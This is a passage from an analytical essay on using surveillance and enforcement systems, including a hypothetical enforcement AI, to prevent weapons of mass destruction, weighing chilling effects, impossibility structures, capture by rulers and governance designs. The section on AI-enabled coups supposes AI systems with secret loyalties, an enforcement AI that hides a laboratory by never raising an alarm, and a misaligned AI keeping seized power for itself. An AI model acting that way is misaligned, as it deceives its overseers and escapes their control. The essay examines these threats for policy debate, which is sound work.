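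Nielsen is hopeful that better design could prevent many abuses. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the NSA seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know, and proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance". This would combine mathematical proofs, where possible, with strong practical safeguards. He notes that existing surveillance systems have usually had little outside oversight or effective competition, and have rarely divided the work among organisations with different motives. This encourages him because it leaves obvious improvements to try. But part of the restraint he observes may come from elections and courts, which an authoritarian government would not gain by copying the design.

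### How people behave when software watches them

Richard Posner, then a federal judge, argued in 2005 that a computer cannot invade privacy merely by sifting data, and that machine sifting keeps people from seeing most private information. If he is right, people have little to fear from a monitor that discloses nothing about them. But being unsure what will trigger a flag may still lead them to change their behaviour, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

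In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA's mass surveillance. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, reported in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent after the leaks. The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people in several countries also made fewer Google searches for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Reading a Wikipedia article about terrorism is lawful, and hardly any of these readers could have expected the police to visit.

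This evidence is limited because interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and comparing the articles with others removes only part of that effect. The leaks also concerned secret surveillance with unclear rules, so a published and narrow tripwire might frighten people less. And some deterrence is welcome if it discourages someone who was planning an attack.

Replacing human watchers with software may not reassure people, however. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek reported in 2024 that participants in their experiments felt less autonomy, complained more and, in a brainstorming task, came up with fewer ideas when they believed an algorithm rather than a person was monitoring them. Telling people that the monitoring would help them improve, and would not be used to judge them, reduced the resistance. That assurance would be false for an enforcement AI, because its purpose is to judge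 people's behaviour.

In a vaccine laboratory, the chilling effect could lead to deaths. A scientist who expects questions about every unusual culture may choose a subject that draws less scrutiny and never study the virus that causes the next epidemic. The system's false alarm rate would not count her case, because she would have dropped the project before the software had anything to flag.

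## Who would control the system, and whether weapon-making should be made impossible

A scientist whose project might be flagged by software can still decide whether to continue, but she loses that choice if every DNA supplier's equipment blocks the sequence she needs. One question is whether a government should ever make a crime impossible, however grave the crime. Another is whether the public could trust anyone with the machinery to do it. Someone could want nerve gas to be impossible to produce and still refuse to give any existing government the power to make it so.

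### Rich's framework

In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), the law professor Michael Rich uses the term "impossibility structure" for a government measure that makes a crime practically impossible to commit. It applies to everyone, without a court first finding that a particular person is dangerous. A car that brakes by itself at every red light qualifies, but a traffic-light camera doesn't, because a driver can still run the light and take the punishment. By this test, a gun-blocking printer is an impossibility structure. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon is only partly one, since it would interrupt some people in the act and deter others.

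Rich's main example is a sensor, then under development, that would stop a car from starting if the driver had drunk too much. Drunk-driving accidents killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009. A working sensor would prevent most of those deaths and many arrests, trials and prison terms. It would also apply equally to all drivers, whereas police officers choose whom to stop.

Weapons are another reason for such measures, because the threat of punishment doesn't deter the apocalyptic residual, the people who would cause mass destruction even if it meant dying in prison. A machine built not to make pathogens stops them as effectively as it stops anyone else.

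The table applies the main costs in Rich's framework to both cases.

| Cost | A car that refuses drunk drivers | A system that stops weapon-making |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Some sober drivers can't start their cars | Some researchers can't get lawful materials |
| Privacy | Records of drinking, which insurers would like to see | Records of orders and experiments, which rivals would like to see |
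| Third parties | Carmakers have to fit the sensor | Suppliers have to screen, and patients may wait longer for a treatment |
| Evasion | Determined drinkers get round the sensor or switch to other drugs | Determined plotters find a gap or switch to other weapons |
| Useful lawbreaking | A husband who has been drinking can't drive his wife to hospital to give birth | A doctor can't make an unapproved antidote in an emergency |
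| Public debate | Fewer trials at which people might question the law | Few people learn what the system refuses |

Rich suggests that it may be better to block a little lawful driving than to allow a little drunk driving. This reverses the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, but a driver wrongly blocked loses an evening, while someone wrongly convicted loses years. The same reasoning supports a DNA supplier refusing suspicious orders that may be lawful, but not a raid on a laboratory on weak evidence.

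A plotter who gives up on a pathogen and uses a lorry instead will probably kill far fewer people. The lorry attack in Nice in 2016 killed 86. Rich's objection that a frustrated criminal may commit some other crime is therefore weaker here. Rich also warns, more relevantly, that the people who get past the system will be the most committed, and that by then the police may have stopped looking for them.

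### Perfect enforcement

In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain was uneasy about technology that makes rules impossible to break. Calo, in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, summarises the worry that such rules may make mistakes permanent, discourage creativity and shift power from citizens to the government.

Calo's example is Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. By 1931 a presidential commission had found that even a historic enforcement effort could not stop everyone from drinking, and the ban was repealed two years later. A few years after that, a doctor at a chemical plant noticed that a compound used in making rubber made workers ill if they drank. Calo doubts that the government would have put the compound in the water supply even if it had known about it earlier. Drinkers' disobedience helped to end the ban.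 If the government had added the compound, they could not have disobeyed, and the ban would have seemed to work.

Some unjust laws ended only because people broke them. Rich cites Mildred and Richard Loving, whose appeal against their convictions led the Supreme Court to strike down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage. Calo imagines an America where perfect enforcement keeps Rosa Parks from ever reaching the front of the bus.

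Weapons that could destroy a city are still the best case for perfect enforcement. Calo repeats Zittrain's question of whether we would really decline to switch off murder if we could. Nobody has to release smallpox to show that the law against it is unjust, and hardly anyone thinks it is. The worry remains serious where the rule covers research that reasonable people consider lawful. A virologist who thinks the list wrongly includes a harmless gene can't order it anyway and defend herself in court, so she needs another way to contest the entry. Rich suggests that such systems should keep a meaningful record of their decisions and let the people affected challenge the technology.

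It may be harder to keep the system limited to weapons. Rich fears that a public pleased with one narrow, well-designed measure will examine the next one less carefully. People can still object, as they did in the 1970s, when American regulators briefly required that new cars not start until the driver fastened the seat belt. Congress banned the requirement after a public outcry. But drivers encountered that device every time they started the car, while few voters would notice if chemical suppliers' software blocked orders for a few more products each year.

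### Resisting a tyrant

Another objection is that citizens must keep the means to overthrow a tyrant. The American Constitution protects gun ownership, and Rich notes that courts might strike down an impossibility structure that prevented some lawful ownership. Whatever its merits for rifles, the argument is weak for weapons of mass destruction. A rebel who released nerve gas in the capital would kill the people he hoped to free. Threatening to release it might frighten the ruler, but any group able to make that threat could also use it against a good government.

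Successful rebels have rarely needed such weapons. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or foreign occupiers, and found that 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. The gap doesn't prove that peaceful methods work better, because violent campaigns may have faced tougher regimes, but it makes it hard to argue that people need private access to weapons such as sarin to protect their liberty.

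Monitoring threatens resistance much more than the loss of weapons does. People planning a strike have to meet and organise before the police find out. If everyone had to wear a camera around their neck, the government could identify the organisers the first time they met, whereas software that screens DNA orders doesn't hinder a protest movement. Bostrom concedes that better social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion.

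### How a ruler could capture the system

Bostrom also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. He writes that if a harmful ideology or a special interest group captured it, it could be "game over for political progress", because the new rulers might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. Even without a coup, an intolerant majority could use the same surveillance to impose its views on everyone else.

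So far, rulers and plotters have needed a lot of help. Bostrom notes that the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators now rely on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants. They argue that advanced AI could end this reliance. An AI workforce might be loyal only to the head of an institution, or secretly loyal to somebody else. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts in strategy, weapons development and cyber attack. An enforcement AI with a secret loyalty could serve it simply by never raising an alarm about one laboratory.

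Davidson describes three routes to power in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. An enforcement AI would help with all three, since it would already have sensors, drones and legal authority to enter buildings. A president who controlled it could claim it had found a weapons workshop in the opposition's headquarters, and few outsiders could check. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, which would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to keep that power for itself.

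Capture would be more dangerous if it were hard to reverse, a risk known as lock-in. Dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or a foreign enemy won a war. But an AI could go on enforcing a dead ruler's orders, and a worldwide system would leave no foreign enemy outside its reach. The regime could still fall, because machines break down and ruling groups quarrel, but it would be protected from some of the usual causes.

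Governments have done enormous harm without such a system. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million people around 1960, far more than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have ever killed. That was about 1 per cent of the world's population, compared with the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of devastation. A captured system could therefore easily do more harm than those weapons have done so far. Whether it would do more harm than the technology Bostrom fears depends largely on how long the capture lasted.

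Several scholars have criticised Bostrom's proposals. Ćirković thinks that some of them, including Hobson and Corry, have misunderstood Bostrom. He argues that Bostrom's measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. This is a fair reading, but in practice the people who assess the threat might also be the people who want the surveillance.

### Four designs of control

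Davidson and his co-authors recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing access to the most advanced ones among several parties, and buying AI for critical government systems from several independent suppliers. These measures make capture harder by involving more people. The table compares four ways to divide control of an enforcement AI.

| Who runs it | Who can switch it off | Who can widen the list of forbidden things | What happens in a disagreement |
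|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Its government | Its government | Other states obey, resist or build their own system |
| A treaty body | Its members, by vote | Its members, by vote | The majority decides, and the losers may leave |
| Rival powers with vetoes | Any one of them, if they must keep renewing the mandate; otherwise only all together | Only all of them together | The old list stays, and contested action stops |
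| A decentralised network | Nobody; each operator controls only its own monitors | Most operators, by changing their software | The network may split |

**One state.** Bostrom writes that, for his hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would be sufficient. This would be the fastest design, but foreigners could not vote the controllers out. Control might also be looser than it looked. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that during much of the Cold War, authority to launch American nuclear weapons extended several ranks down the chain of command. Still more officers were physically able to launch them. It would also be important to count everyone who could operate an enforcement AI, including those without permission.

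**A treaty body.** A treaty body that decides by vote can act even when one country objects. In 2017 Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end the work of a team that had blamed Syria's government for chemical attacks. In June 2018, members of the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW, which implements the treaty, identify attackers in Syria. The vote did not make Russia or Syria accept the findings. A majority could also add items to the list even if a minority considers them harmless.

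**Rival powers with vetoes.** Bostrom suggests a system that operates only if several independent stakeholders give permission. Suppose five powers hold keys. Each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abuse of the system, and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing an action that is really needed. If they decide independently, the number of approvals required has these effects:

| Approvals required | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a needed action fails |
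|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

A three-of-five rule would be less sensible than it looks because the powers would not decide independently. Allies would tend to vote together, and a power would almost certainly refuse an inspection of its own laboratories. If all five had to agree, each could block action against itself. If only three had to agree, they could send the system into the territory of a fourth that had nuclear weapons, which might start a war.

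**A decentralised network.** The network of mutual monitors that Peterson and colleagues favour would be hard for anyone to take over, unless most operators used the same company's AI, but its mistakes would also be hard to correct. Operators might disagree about a correction, as participants in the cryptocurrency Ethereum did after a theft in 2016. Most of them changed the shared record to recover the money, while a minority refused and kept the old version going. Two versions of a currency can coexist, but if the monitoring network split and kept two lists of forbidden pathogens, a plotter could move to the region with the shorter list.

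No design is best for every decision, so a sensible system would probably use different rules for different powers. Refusing an order for a listed pathogen could be automatic. An addition to the list could require four votes out of five and lapse after a year unless the members renewed it. Any member could suspend the system on its own territory, provided the others learned of it immediately. A member that wanted to cheat could then escape the monitoring, but not secretly, and members would have a way out if somebody seized central control of the system.

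### States that already have the weapons

A system that left the nine nuclear-armed states' arsenals alone while stopping everyone else from building their own would make those states' advantage permanent. The United States faced this problem in 1946 when it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. It offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

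States without nuclear weapons have since gained more reasons to be cautious. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so they might not have protected it, but other governments have still concluded that giving up weapons is risky. India has long objected to a system that lets some states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to others, which a senior Indian politician called "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Members can withdraw from the existing treaty, but no state could opt out of an enforcement AI that worked as intended.

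Bostrom's solution is strong global governance. An international body could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated. The second option would end the unfairness between states, but anyone who took control of that body would have both the surveillance and the nuclear weapons. Bostrom also argues that if a single attacker could kill billions, no country could be allowed to opt out of surveillance. He compares a country that did, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that harbours pirates. The comparison follows from his premise, but it means the first state to be coerced might be a well-run democracy.

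A fairer bargain would tie each extension of the system to verified cuts in existing nuclear arsenals. For example, states without nuclear weapons might accept monitoring of a new kind of facility each time the nuclear powers dismantled an agreed number of warheads. The nuclear powers have shown little interest in this so far. Bostrom points out that decades of effort during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament, even though both sides recognized the danger.

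### Building the system early and leaving it off

Bostrom cites that history as one reason to build a surveillance system early and leave most of it unused. Governments can argue about an agreement for decades, and one may turn against it just as another comes to support it. A dangerous discovery could spread much faster. In his example, a laboratory publishes a paper, and within a week a blogger who wants more readers explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction.

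Bostrom acknowledges the danger of such a system by quoting the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities can activate only with a warrant. The authorities might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would give anyone who later took control a powerful tool to use against the public. Bostrom calls such a capacity "turnkey totalitarianism".

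He offers two replies. A careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would start in a crisis, and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. Even if it increased that risk, the protection might be worth it. The first reply depends on the project staying careful after its founders have left, and the second depends on numbers that nobody has. Even a 0.1 per cent annual chance of capture would add up to almost 10 per cent over a century, whether or not the emergency ever came.

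Singapore provides a small example of how governments can be tempted to use a surveillance system beyond its original purpose. In 2020 its government promised to use data from its TraceTogether system only to trace people exposed to covid. In January 2021, ministers revealed that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. Such promises are hard to keep because there can be good reasons to break them, such as solving a murder.

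A system on standby would also be largely untested. Its operators would discover its real false alarm rate during the emergency, when they had the least time to correct it. Regular exercises would help, but realistic ones would require switching the cameras on and monitoring people when there was no emergency.

More warning would weaken the case for a general standby system. Ćirković proposes mapping which technologies depend on which others, so that governments could see dangerous inventions coming and steer research away from them. He compares this to consulting a car mechanic who understands how the parts fit together, instead of having the manufacturer monitor every part constantly. The map would be incomplete, and parts of it would have to stay secret because it would also show attackers where to look. But even a few years' notice of a particular danger would give governments time to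 build a defence against it.

Narrower standby measures would also be useful. If every DNA supplier and synthesiser already screened its orders, an authority could add a newly dangerous sequence to the screening list on the day the blogger posted his explanation. This would cover many of the biological cases without putting cameras in people's homes, though it would not stop an attack with a weapon made from glass, metal and a battery.
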